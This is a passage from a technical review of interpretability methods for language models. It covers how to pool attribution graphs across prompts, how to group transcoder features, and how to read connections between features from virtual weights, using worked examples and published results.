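The steady edge scores 0.5 with either exponent. The intermittent edge scores (0.5 × √1)² = 0.25 when the exponent ρ is 1/2 and √(0.5 × 1²) = 0.71 when it is 2. Friedman and Song use both exponents and call the results "breadth" and "peak". Their tool applies the formula to scores for whole features rather than edges. It first divides each prompt's scores by their median, so that one prompt with large values cannot dominate, and discards features that move in opposite directions on different phrasings. They released the tool without evaluating it, so only the arithmetic supports these exponents.

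The table adds a third edge, which changes sign, and some other rules.

| Pooling rule | 1 on half the prompts, 0 on the rest | 0.5 on every prompt | 1 on half the prompts, −1 on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean of absolute values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Power mean, exponent 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Power mean, exponent 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mean over prompts where the edge is present | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
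| Share of prompts where the edge is present | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The exponent of 1/2 and the share of prompts where an edge is present are the most useful for claims about every input, because an edge that is missing on half the prompts cannot be the whole mechanism. An exponent of 2 is better for finding mechanisms that matter a lot on a few prompts. The mean over prompts where the edge is present measures how strong the edge is when it operates, but it should be reported with the share of prompts.

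The advantage of the plain mean over all of these is that it preserves the sums in the single-prompt graphs. The mean edges into a feature add up to its mean preactivation, apart from a constant, as long as the researcher includes every prompt and counts missing edges as zero. Expected residual attribution, which Ameisen and colleagues use to rank connections between features, is an average of this kind.

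Pruning should come after pooling. An edge with a strength of 0.05 on every prompt may fall below the threshold in every graph, and pruning first would then reduce its pooled strength to zero. A zero may also mean that the source feature was inactive or that no attention head carried its output to the target, and these three causes have different implications for a global claim.

Pooling each edge separately discards information about which edges occur together, whichever rule the researcher chooses. Suppose features A and B each contribute to a target on half the prompts. They might do so on the same prompts, as two parts of one mechanism, or on different prompts, as alternatives. Every rule in the table gives the same scores in both cases. A pooled graph can also contain a path that is absent from every single-prompt graph. If A affects B only on the first 50 prompts and B affects C only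 on the other 50, the pooled graph shows a path from A to C through B.

### When one concept has no single feature

Matching by feature number assumes that the same feature is active whenever the model uses the same concept. This assumption often fails because of feature splitting, in which a transcoder has several narrow features for what a reader would call one concept. The "DAG" graph, for example, had three features for the word "digital". Friedman and Song also found that changing a single feature rarely had much effect on the model's answer, which they attribute to splitting.

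Suppose twelve prompts contain the word "during", and a different feature represents it depending on what follows. One feature is active on the six prompts where a war is named, another on the four with a season, and a third on the two with a meeting. When active, each contributes 1 to the same later feature, which represents that the text is giving a time. A rule that keeps only edges present on at least 75% of prompts would delete all three edges, although "during" contributes 1 on every prompt. The edges' power means with exponent 1/2 are 0.25, 0.11 and 0.03, which add up to only 0.39.

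If the researcher merges the three features into one supernode before pooling, the supernode's edge is 1 on all twelve prompts and gets the maximum score under every rule in the table. The plain means of the separate edges (0.5, 0.33 and 0.17) also add up to 1, so the plain mean gives the same result whether merging or pooling comes first. With any of the nonlinear rules, merging should come first.

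Supernodes can be misleading because they assume that the merged features play the same role on the prompts being studied. If the feature for "during the war" also activates features for battles, the merged "during" node will have an edge to "battle", which wrongly implies that "during the summer" activates those features too. Researchers should therefore keep a record of the separate features and check whether their outgoing edges match.

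### Grouping features automatically

Grouping the features of one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, which is too slow for hundreds of prompts. The automatic methods differ mainly in the evidence they use to group features.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) group features by written descriptions. The language model GPT-5 mini describes each feature from the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes, then sorts the descriptions into groups. They tested this on 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, where the model must identify Texas before it can answer "Austin". The method produced a group for the intermediate place on 97 prompts. On two of the others, it missed relevant features that were in the graph, and on the third, the pruned graph contained no such features.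 Suppressing the group lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its activity raised it.

The method costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features, which is cheap enough to apply it to a whole dataset. But it groups each graph's features separately, so someone still has to match "Texas" in one graph with "Ohio" in the next. It also ignores the edges and each feature's layer and position. On arithmetic prompts, the groups were too coarse to reveal the structure that earlier work had found.

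Birardi and Paulo group features by their behaviour on four or five extra prompts, called probes. For example, one feature in the graph for the Dallas question is better described as promoting "capital" as the next word than as detecting the word "is". It is most active on "is" in that graph, but on the probes it is also active on "the" and "as", always just before "capital". Fixed rules assign each feature one of four roles: detecting a particular word, detecting a family of related words, representing a relation, or promoting a particular output. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

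The rules sorted 458 of the 1,182 features in the Dallas graph into eight groups. These groups accounted for more of the computation than an existing set of human labels, with a completeness score of 0.83 versus 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.53 versus 0.30. The comparison is uneven because the human annotator had labelled only 21 features.

A more informative test started from questions about the other 49 states. When Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for each state and amplified those for Texas, the answer changed to "Austin" for 40 states, and for 38 when they used the human labels for Texas. Random features from the same layers never produced this change, and the most influential features, chosen without regard to meaning, produced it for at most six states. A state counted as a success if any of several combinations of groups worked, which somewhat inflates the count of 40.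 However, they didn't freeze attention, which made success harder to achieve than in many earlier experiments.

Grouping features by role also partly solves the problem of matching nodes across graphs. The "Texas" group in one graph and the "Ohio" group in another both represent the state that contains the city, so a researcher can treat them as the same node even though they share no features. The pooled graph then describes a lookup from city to state to capital. This is closer to a general algorithm than any list of features, although the researcher supplied the variables "city", "state" and "capital".

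*ADAG* groups features by what drives them and what they affect. For each prompt, it calculates how much every input token contributed to each feature and how much the feature contributed to each likely output. For each pair of features, it then computes an input similarity and an output similarity and takes their harmonic mean. If the input similarity is 0.9 but the output similarity is 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.5. This keeps features that respond to the same words but have different effects in separate groups. With 16 groups on the capitals task, only 0.1% of pairs within a group had wholly opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method.

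The method averages these similarities over the prompts on which both features appear, and sets the similarity to zero if they never appear together. This is a problem for split features like those in the "during" example, which may play the same role on different prompts but never appear on the same one. The clustering can still group them through a third feature that resembles both, but without direct evidence that the two are similar. Probes avoid this problem because the researcher can test both features on the same new text.

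Network motif analysis compares graphs without matching their features. Biologists developed it to study how genes regulate one another. It counts small wiring patterns and compares the counts with those in randomly rewired graphs. One such pattern is the feedforward loop, in which A affects C both directly and through B. An informal analysis of 99 public attribution graphs found that every graph had more of these loops than expected, whatever the task. Researchers can't use such a common pattern to determine whether a model uses the same mechanism for two prompts, so motif counts are better suited to picking out unusual graphs for inspection.

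### One task, several circuits

All these steps assume that the prompts share a mechanism. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on indirect object identification, one of the most studied tasks in the field. Given "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the model should continue with "Kelly". Earlier studies had looked for a single circuit that performs the task.

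Franco and colleagues wrote 15 versions of the sentence, each with the recipient named first or second, and sampled 100 prompts for each combination. They ran these 3,000 prompts through GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly.

The tracing method ACC++ explains attention patterns, which attribution graphs usually treat as fixed. It starts with the components that directly raise the logit of the correct name. For each attention head among them, it looks for the signals that made the head attend where it did. A signal is what one earlier component writes along one of the directions that the head's QK circuit reads. ACC++ removes the most important signals one by one until the head's attention to that position falls below 2.5 times its share under uniform attention. The removed signals become edges of the circuit,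 and the process repeats for earlier heads.

All three models used more than one circuit for the task. Franco and colleagues clustered the circuits by how many signals they shared and found different groupings in each model. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits divided mainly by whether the prompt names the recipient first or second. In Pythia-160M, which has a similar size and architecture, they grouped by wording. In Gemma 2 2B, they separated weakly by name order, but many clusters mixed prompts with different name orders and wordings.

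The signals suggest why name order affects GPT-2. When the recipient comes second, as Kelly does, four heads mark that name as the second item in a pair. Another head writes a matching signal at the end of the prompt, and head 9 in layer 9 then attends to "Kelly" and copies it. This can't work when the recipient comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", so the model relies on more general signals about parallel structure. Head 9 in layer 9 copies the name in both cases, but the signals it receives point in nearly unrelated or opposing directions. A pooled graph of heads would hide this difference because it would show the head as one node with one role.

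The families are looser than described above. In GPT-2, the average distance between circuits with the same name order was 0.96 to 0.98 times the average across all prompts. If the two orders had about equal numbers of prompts, circuits from different orders were only about 6% further apart than circuits from the same order. Wording made a clearer difference in Pythia, where the ratio was 0.78 to 0.92. Most of the variation is therefore within families, and it is unclear how much of it affects what the circuits do. The descriptions of the signals are also uncertain, since a language model wrote them and only 63% of GPT-2's signals and 31% of Gemma's passed a statistical test of whether the description fits.

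Franco and colleagues represent a family by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. This circuit comes from a real prompt, so every path in it occurred, whereas an average can contain paths that never did. But it may include details peculiar to that prompt, and it doesn't show how much the rest of the family varies, so it makes sense to publish it with the share of prompts on which each of its edges appears.

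### Sorting the prompts before finding circuits

If the prompts in a dataset may rely on several mechanisms, a researcher can try to separate the prompts before pooling. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first showed why the usual test does not reveal a mixture of mechanisms. They measured faithfulness, which is 1 if a circuit matches the full model's preference for the right answer and 0 if it does no better than a model with every component disabled.

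In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found one circuit for addition and another for entity binding, which requires remembering which object is in which box. Each circuit failed on the other task, with the addition circuit scoring −0.17 on entity binding and the entity-binding circuit 0.12 on addition. They then extracted a single circuit from an equal mix of the two sets of prompts. It scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.60 for the entity-binding circuit. A researcher who saw only these high scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms. Of the combined circuit's edges, 28% were in both original circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

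The same can happen inside one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, which differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter, and tested circuits from each variant on related variants in up to three models. This gave 136 pairs:

- In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant.
- In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did.
- In 7 pairs, neither did.

The seven pairs are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. The 86 pairs are harder to interpret, because one circuit may contain the other or the two may partly overlap. For example, in Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 on recalling the eighth. Comparing edges alone would have missed much of this, because pairs that worked in both directions shared a median of 54% of their edges, about the same as pairs that worked in only one direction.

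The proposed remedy clusters the prompts and then finds a circuit for each cluster. For each prompt, the method scores every edge and keeps the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. It compresses each set to 20 numbers and groups prompts with similar numbers. It then runs an existing circuit-finding method on each cluster.

Clustering worked well on mixtures of different tasks, where every cluster contained prompts from only one task. Within a task, the clusters separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. The circuits from those clusters divided the prompts clearly in four of these pairs and weakly in one. Random clusters produced a division in two of the seven, so the improvement is real but rests on few cases. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting.

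Rai and colleagues also gave the method the number of variants in each task, because choosing the number automatically produced too many clusters. A researcher exploring an unfamiliar behaviour won't have that number. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, which is right until someone has tested each cluster's circuit on the other clusters' prompts.

### Testing the pooled graph

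An average score on prompts like those in the sample is a weak test, as the mixture of addition and entity binding showed. A better test is to leave out an entire wording or kind of example, pool the graphs from the remaining prompts, and check the combined graph on the ones left out. If the circuit fails there, that failure marks a limit of the domain. Scores for individual prompts are also worth keeping, since a mean of 0.8 may come from a circuit that scores 0.8 on every prompt or from one that scores 1 on four fifths of them and 0 on the rest.

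Interventions also need a comparison, because changing hundreds of features at once will often change the answer for reasons unrelated to their labels. Birardi and Paulo address this by comparing their interventions with interventions on random features and on the most influential ones. The random features came from the same layers in the same numbers, so this comparison tests whether the meaning of the group matters. For a pooled graph, the researcher should choose the features and the strength of the intervention on the original prompts and keep both fixed on the new ones. If they are tuned for each new prompt, the experiment no longer tests a general claim.

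### Is a pooled graph a mechanism or a summary of the sample?

A pooled graph is arguably only a summary. Its edges change if the researcher adds more prompts of one kind, even though the model has not changed. It can contain paths that no prompt used. It also averages over attention patterns without explaining them, so it may show that a connection operates on 60% of prompts without showing which ones.

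The best reply is that every empirical generalisation starts from a sample and should be judged by whether it holds on new cases. If a graph pooled over some wordings correctly predicts the effect of interventions on other wordings, it has captured something about the model that does not depend on the original list. Splitting the prompts into families strengthens this reply, because each family can come with a condition for when its graph applies. For example, "GPT-2 marks the recipient as the second item in a pair when the recipient's name comes second" covers every input that meets the condition, so a single new sentence could count against it.

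This reply works for claims that have a stated condition and have passed a test on new kinds of prompts, but not for a pooled graph with only an average score. Even a successful test doesn't show whether another circuit would fit the behaviour equally well, or whether separate explanations can be merged without adding connections that the model never uses together. The grouping studies also show that much of the apparent generality can come from the researcher's labels, as when "Texas" and "Ohio" become the same node.

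A combined graph depends on the sampled prompts through their activations and attention patterns. The virtual weights behind its edges don't depend on the sample, so they also apply to prompts outside it, and researchers can calculate them without running the model.

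## Reading connections between features from the weights

In principle, a table of all the virtual weights in a transcoder would show how any feature can directly affect any other, whatever the text. But most entries have no effect on real text, and the main difficulty is finding the ones that do.

### The fixed part of a connection

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* introduced this way of reading transcoders. In its example, an experiment on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames helps activate a later feature. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish-surname feature is sometimes active without activating the later one.

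Transcoders make such questions easier because the contribution of one feature to another at the same position has two separate factors. If the earlier feature i has activation a_i and decoder vector d_i, and the later feature j has encoder vector e_j, the contribution is

a_i × (d_i · e_j)

The activation depends on the input, while the virtual weight, the dot product d_i · e_j, depends only on the transcoder. On a given prompt, the model also divides the sum by a normalisation denominator before feature j receives it, but this scales all of j's inputs at that position equally and so doesn't change their order.

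The older sparse autoencoders don't allow this split, because they find features in a layer's activations without approximating the layer's computation. The strength of a connection between their features through an MLP layer therefore still depends on the input.

Replacing the decoder vector with each token's embedding gives a de-embedding, which scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly it directly activates a feature. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". The feature apparently detects surnames, mainly Polish ones, and the researchers could see this without running the model on any text.

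The researchers also tested the approach in blind case studies. In each, they picked a random feature in the ninth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers and tried to work out its meaning without reading any text that activates it. They could trace circuits on prompts, but the words were hidden and they saw only index numbers. For one feature, the trace led back to first-layer features whose de-embeddings pointed to a semicolon, an opening bracket and years such as 1973. It also led to a middle-layer feature with strong virtual weights from features for Eastern European and English surnames. The researchers guessed that the feature detects semicolons between references in academic citations, and the hidden texts confirmed this. They inferred the meanings from the weights, but still needed a prompt to know which of the many connections to follow.

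### Virtual weights in a cross-layer transcoder

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. Its virtual weight to a later feature includes every vector that it writes before the later feature reads the residual stream:

V_ij = ( Σ_ℓ d_i^ℓ ) · e_j, for all layers ℓ with ℓ_i ≤ ℓ < ℓ_j

Here ℓ_i and ℓ_j are the layers of the two features, and d_i^ℓ is the vector that feature i adds at layer ℓ. Suppose the source is in layer 2 and the target is in layer 5. If the target's encoder has dot products of 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 with the source's vectors for layers 2, 3 and 4, the virtual weight is their sum, 0.5. When the source's activation is 4, it adds 2 to the target's preactivation. The source's vectors for layer 5 and beyond are added too late to affect this target.

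This weight covers only one of the three kinds of path that Ameisen and colleagues distinguish:

- A residual-direct path stays at one position and runs straight from the source's decoders to the target's encoder. V_ij is its strength.
- An attention-direct path passes through one or more attention heads but no other feature. It also has a fixed weight, which includes the heads' OV matrices, but the attention shares on each prompt scale it.
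- An indirect path passes through other features.

An edge in an attribution graph is the sum of the residual-direct and attention-direct contributions. An indirect path appears in the table of virtual weights as a chain of entries, but the product of those entries isn't necessarily the path's effect. For example, if feature A adds 2 to feature B's input, and B needs 3 to become active, A has no effect on feature C through B unless other inputs supply the remaining 1.

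Researchers can calculate attention-direct weights for a particular head if they already know that it matters. In GPT-2 small, one head in layer 9 helps the model continue a range of years with a later year. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* calculated the fixed connections through this head from first-layer features to features in MLP layer 10. The strongest connections came from features with two-digit numbers among their top tokens. Only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be chance. But the researchers had found the head by tracing a prompt. A table of the weights through every head would be far larger. It would still omit paths through several heads in a row, and it wouldn't show where each head attends on a given prompt.

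### Large weights between unrelated features

The obvious way to read the table is to choose a feature and list its largest virtual weights. Ameisen and colleagues tried this in the 18-layer model with a feature that promotes the names of games. Two of the strongest connections made sense, one with another "say a game name" feature and one with a feature for ultimate frisbee. Many others were with features that were hard to interpret or weren't clearly related to games.

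This can happen because of superposition. Millions of features share the dimensions of the residual stream, so an encoder vector overlaps at least slightly with nearly every decoder vector. If two features are never active together, even a large weight between them never contributes to the target's activation. Such interference weights can easily outnumber the useful ones. In a CLT with 10 million features, if one in every 10,000 unrelated features had a large weight to a given target, that target would have about 1,000 misleading connections. The next section covers measurements of how common interference weights are.

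### Weighting connections by coactivation

One remedy is to combine each virtual weight with data on how often, and how strongly, the two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues define the expected residual attribution (ERA) as

ERA_ij = V_ij × E[1(a_j > 0) a_i]

The expression 1(a_j > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over many tokens. ERA is therefore the average contribution along the residual-direct path, counting tokens where the target is inactive as zero.

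The target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more influence to tokens where the target is strongly active, because it is often unclear what weak activations mean:

TWERA_ij = V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

Suppose the target is active on 5% of tokens, always at 2. The table compares four possible sources.

| Source feature | V | ERA | TWERA | Does the score make sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active at 4 whenever the target is active | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | Yes, it adds 2 each time |
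| Never active with the target, and has no effect on it | 3 | 0 | 0 | Yes, this is interference |
| Always silences the target when active | −5 | 0 | 0 | No, it decides when the target is inactive |
| Active at 50 on every token | 0.05 | 0.125 | 2.5 | Only partly, because it adds the same amount everywhere |

For the first source, E[1(a_j > 0) a_i] is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, and multiplying by 0.5 gives an ERA of 0.1. For TWERA, E[a_i a_j] is 0.05 × 4 × 2 = 0.4 and E[a_j] is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. Their ratio is 4, so TWERA is 0.5 × 4 = 2. If the target were active on 0.05% of tokens, ERA would fall to 0.001, but TWERA would still be 2. ERA is better for finding connections that matter often, and TWERA is better for finding what drives a particular target, even one that is rarely active.

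The most serious error is in the third source's scores. Both scores miss suppression, as attribution graphs do, because they count every token where the target is inactive as zero. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that neither weighting by coactivation nor attribution in general handles suppression well. For single prompts, they suggest searching for inactive features that would become active if one other feature were removed. The same idea could work across a dataset. For a direct connection, a researcher could subtract the source's contribution from the target's preactivation on each token and count how often the result passes the activation threshold. For example, if the preactivation is −2 and the source contributed −5, removing the source would raise the preactivation to 3.

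The fourth source has a tiny virtual weight but gets the highest scores. Ameisen and colleagues found many connections with an extremely small virtual weight but a strong TWERA. TWERA therefore removes interference but also changes which connections appear important. It also makes the results depend on data again, since a connection that matters in computer code may get a low score on a sample of news articles.

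When the researchers sorted the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top ones were interpretable, and both sensible connections from the first list remained. This is encouraging, but features that are active together are often related in meaning, so the list might look sensible even if the virtual weights contributed nothing. Ruling this out would require comparing the combined score with coactivation alone.

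### A comparison in vision models

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, made this comparison on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. They trained CLTs for three models: CLIP, which learned from captioned images; DINO, which learned from unlabelled images; and a classifier trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. They calculated virtual weights with the same formula and multiplied each by the share of cases in which both features were active. Unlike ERA, this score does not account for how strongly the source is active.

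For each of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, they found the ten earlier features with the highest scores and replaced their activations with average values. If the scores identify important features, the model should then classify fewer images correctly.

| Features replaced with their average | CLIP accuracy | DINO accuracy | Supervised classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
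| Random features | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by raw virtual weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by coactivation alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by the combined score | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The combined score had the largest effect in all three models, so the virtual weights add information that coactivation lacks. The result is clear for CLIP and the supervised classifier. For DINO, the combined score lowered accuracy by only 5 points more than raw weights did, and replacing random features changed accuracy by 3 to 6 points, so that difference could be noise. Replacing a feature's activation also affects everything the feature connects to, so the experiment doesn't show that any particular edge is real.

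Chen and colleagues also used the weights to look for spurious correlations, which are cues that a model relies on to recognise an object although they seldom occur with it. They searched for source features with a large virtual weight to a class's main feature but low coactivation with it on images of that class. They found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which match earlier findings.

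But a large weight with low coactivation is also the usual sign of interference, so it could mean either that the model is using a misleading cue or that the weight does nothing. Graffiti and bird feeders are plausible cues because they sometimes appear with freight cars and hummingbirds. For less familiar features, a researcher would need to activate the feature for the suspected cue on images without that cue and see whether the model became more likely to predict the class.

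The researchers also added up the weights between layers to compare the models. CLIP had its densest connections among the deep layers, DINO between early and middle layers, and the supervised classifier mostly between neighbouring layers. Each model has its own transcoder, so some of these differences may come from how the transcoders were trained.

### Addition, the clearest success

Ameisen and colleagues also tried restricting the analysis to a small domain instead of weighting every connection by coactivation. They took the 10,000 addition prompts from "calc: 0+0=" to "calc: 99+99=" and kept only the Claude 3.5 Haiku features active on at least 10 of them. They then read the unadjusted virtual weights between these features. They analyzed the 18-layer model similarly and published an interactive map of the connections among 2,931 of its features.

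The researchers labeled each feature by plotting its activation at the "=" sign on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A feature for numbers ending in 9 produces regular stripes, one that depends on the sum produces diagonal lines, and one for "6 plus 9" produces a lattice of points. The plot completely describes when a feature is active on these prompts, so the researchers did not have to guess what the feature meant from examples.

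The features formed three main groups:

- "Add" features respond to one of the two numbers. They may detect its final digit, its exact value or its approximate size.
- Lookup-table features respond to a combination of the two numbers, such as one ending in 6 and the other in 9, or two numbers of about a certain size.
- Sum features respond to a property of the result, such as a final digit of 5 or a value near 92.

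The virtual weights connect the groups in the order a calculation would need. Add features feed lookup-table features, which feed sum features, which feed more precise sum features and finally the output. As with 36+59, separate paths handle the final digit and the approximate size. Some connections skip steps; the "6 plus 9" feature, for example, also directly promotes every answer that ends in 5. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last few layers, so the model seems to combine many partial rules rather than follow one procedure.

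The lookup-table features may seem unnecessary, since a model could perhaps go straight from the two numbers to their sum. Ameisen and colleagues show why a single feature can't do this. Suppose a "sum is 5" feature reads the two numbers directly. Its preactivation P is then one amount for the first number plus another for the second, apart from a constant, so

P(1+4) + P(2+3) = P(1+3) + P(2+4)

The "sum is 5" feature should be active for 1+4 and 2+3, so both terms on the left must be above the threshold. At least one term on the right must then be above it too, so the feature will wrongly be active for 1+3 or 2+4. An intermediate layer avoids this error because one lookup-table feature can detect 1+4, another can detect 2+3, and both can feed the "sum is 5" feature. The transcoder's arithmetic therefore requires the structure found in the virtual weights, which makes that structure more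 credible than a list of connections that merely look sensible.

The narrow domain helps partly because it removes most of the feature pairs that could interfere. Ten million features form about 50 trillion pairs, but 2,931 form only about 4.3 million. The narrow domain also lets the researchers describe every feature exactly, and the "=" position has the same role in every prompt because the wording is fixed.

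Another advantage is that the restriction applies to single features, not pairs. Suppose the "6 plus 9" feature always silences a feature for sums that end in 4. The two are never active together, so their TWERA would be zero. But each is active on some of the 10,000 prompts, so both pass the filter and the negative weight between them remains visible. The disadvantage is that some interference can remain, because two features may both be active in the domain but on different sums.

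The 18-layer model had the same families of features as Claude 3.5 Haiku, but its features were less precise. It answered 98.6% of the prompts correctly, compared with 100% for Haiku. Finding the same structure in two models with separately trained transcoders makes it less likely that the structure is an accident of one training run. Repeating the 36+59 interventions on a sample of other sums would be a good test of the general circuit.

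Few other behaviours have as clear a structure as addition. Ameisen and colleagues found most global connections hard to understand, although they did find that features for harmful requests in general receive input from features for particular kinds of harm. They could also list every possible input for addition, which nobody can do for a domain such as harmful requests.

### Keeping only unusually large weights

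Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, avoid coactivation statistics because these make the result depend on the dataset. Their method, WeightLens, assumes that a virtual weight is meaningful only if it is far larger than the others. It uses such outliers to describe each transcoder feature by the tokens that activate it, starting with the first layer:

1. Calculate the direct effect of every token in the vocabulary on the feature, and keep tokens whose effect is an outlier. The threshold is 4 standard deviations from the mean for GPT-2 and 4.5 for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.
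2. Calculate the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers, keep those beyond 3 standard deviations, and add the tokens that describe these earlier features to the list.
3. Run the model on each candidate token alone, and keep only the tokens that activate the feature.

WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. In Gemma and Llama, it worked least often in the middle layers, where many features depend on context. The researchers compared its Gemma descriptions with ones that a language model wrote after seeing texts that activate each feature. The WeightLens descriptions were generally better for writing new text that activates the feature. They did worse on a test of whether the feature is active only on what the description covers, probably because many features also respond to contexts that single tokens can't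 capture.

The outlier assumption fails in several examples. For example, a feature in layer 21 of Gemma responds to insects that live on plants, especially their larvae, but one of its strongest connections is to an unrelated feature for questions and FAQ pages. Large weights like this are expected by chance. Each layer of Gemma's transcoder has about 16,000 features, and if their weights to a target followed a normal distribution, about 20 per layer would be more than 3 standard deviations above the mean. A target in layer 21 would then have over 400 accidental outliers. The third step, which uses the model's activations, is therefore needed to separate many of the real connections from accidental ones.

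For a feature in layer 20 that responds to "all", the tokens with the largest direct weights are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", and none of them activates it. The useful connection is from another "all" feature in layer 18. It is also prominent in an attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all", which supports the assumption in this case. De-embeddings alone would have given the wrong description here, although they worked well for the surname feature in GPT-2.

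The final check can also remove connections that are probably real. For example, a feature in layer 3 is active on Python code that draws charts with the Matplotlib library, and a feature for "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to it. But the word "plots" alone doesn't activate the layer 3 feature, so the method discards that token. It keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature, so the resulting description is accurate but incomplete. Golimblevskaia and colleagues conclude that the weights reveal a connection here, but that data from real inputs is needed to tell whether it is meaningful.

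### Do the weights describe the model or its replacement?

The encoders and decoders in all these calculations belong to the transcoder and don't exist in the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an explanation based on a CLT primarily explains the substitute model, and holds for the original only if the substitute is faithful to it.

A toy problem on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows how a transcoder can copy the outputs but not the mechanism. A one-layer model computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, using one neuron for positive values and another for negative ones:

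|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Suppose the model has three inputs and the point (1, 1, 1) appears very often in the training data. The model processes this point with three neurons, but because training penalises active features, a transcoder can do better with one feature that recognises the whole point and produces the right output. That feature has virtual weights like any other, but it corresponds to nothing in the model.

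A CLT can also skip steps, as it did with the logical functions in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. If the original model computes B from A and then C from B, the virtual weights may show a strong direct connection from A to C. The CLT and the model agree as long as B follows A. On an input where something else suppresses B, the virtual weight would wrongly predict that C is active.

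The evidence is better for features that resemble single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski count a transcoder feature as neuron-like if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the input and output weights of the same neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these features make up from 5.9% (in the 1B model) to 37.1% (in the 27B model) of the transcoder's features. They are active so often that they account for 57.9% to 82.8% of all activations there. They are much less common in early layers.

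If two features are both neuron-like, a researcher can check the virtual weight between them by calculating the corresponding weight between the two neurons. The two weights may still differ, because a cosine similarity of 0.7 leaves about half of a vector's squared length in other directions, which can cause interference. If they do, the weight between the neurons is the better guide to the model, because it belongs to the original model.

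The remaining features are harder to check. In transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the encoders of these features often stayed close to their random starting values, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48 between the starting and trained encoders. Some of the virtual weights into such a feature must therefore come from the random start. In a JumpReLU transcoder, the encoders of most features that were ever active had moved much further, so this was less of a problem.

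Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which other researchers had traced largely to 28 neurons in layer 18. In three open transcoders, most of the features that wrote to the relevant part of the residual stream were near-copies of these neurons, and only the near-copies had strong effects on the answer. Removing their contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. This supports reading addition circuits from transcoder weights, at least where the features match neurons. The same may not hold for the addition circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which came from a cross-layer transcoder, where features may resemble neurons less. Until someone makes the same comparison for Claude, the virtual weights in that circuit describe the transcoder exactly but remain a well-supported hypothesis about the model.

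## Separating working weights from interference

Coactivation statistics filter out many interference weights, the unwanted connections that exist because features share dimensions. But these statistics miss suppression, and they don't show whether a connection improves the model's predictions. To test this, researchers removed virtual weights one at a time and recorded how the loss changed, first in toy models and then in a one-layer language model.

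### Why unwanted connections are unavoidable

Suppose a model has three source features, for French, Python code and cookery, and each should activate one matching target feature in a later layer. The intended table of virtual weights has three 1s and six 0s. With three dimensions, each topic could have its own. With only two, the model can space the three directions evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart, and each target can read along its source's direction. This gives the following weights:

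| | French target | Python target | Cookery target |
|---|---|---|---|
| French source | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Python source | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Cookery source | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

On a French novel, only the French source is active. The French target receives 1 and the other two receive −0.5, which their thresholds set to zero, so the unwanted weights have no effect on the output. On a French recipe, two sources are active, and the French and cookery targets each receive only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The weight between French and Python is just as large, but it matters only if a text contains both.

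The intended table has three independent rows, which no arrangement in two dimensions can produce. Each row comes from a direction in the plane, and among three directions in a plane, at least one is always a combination of the others. In the table above, each row is the negative of the sum of the other two. The same limit applies at any size, so even finding perfect features would not remove the unwanted weights.

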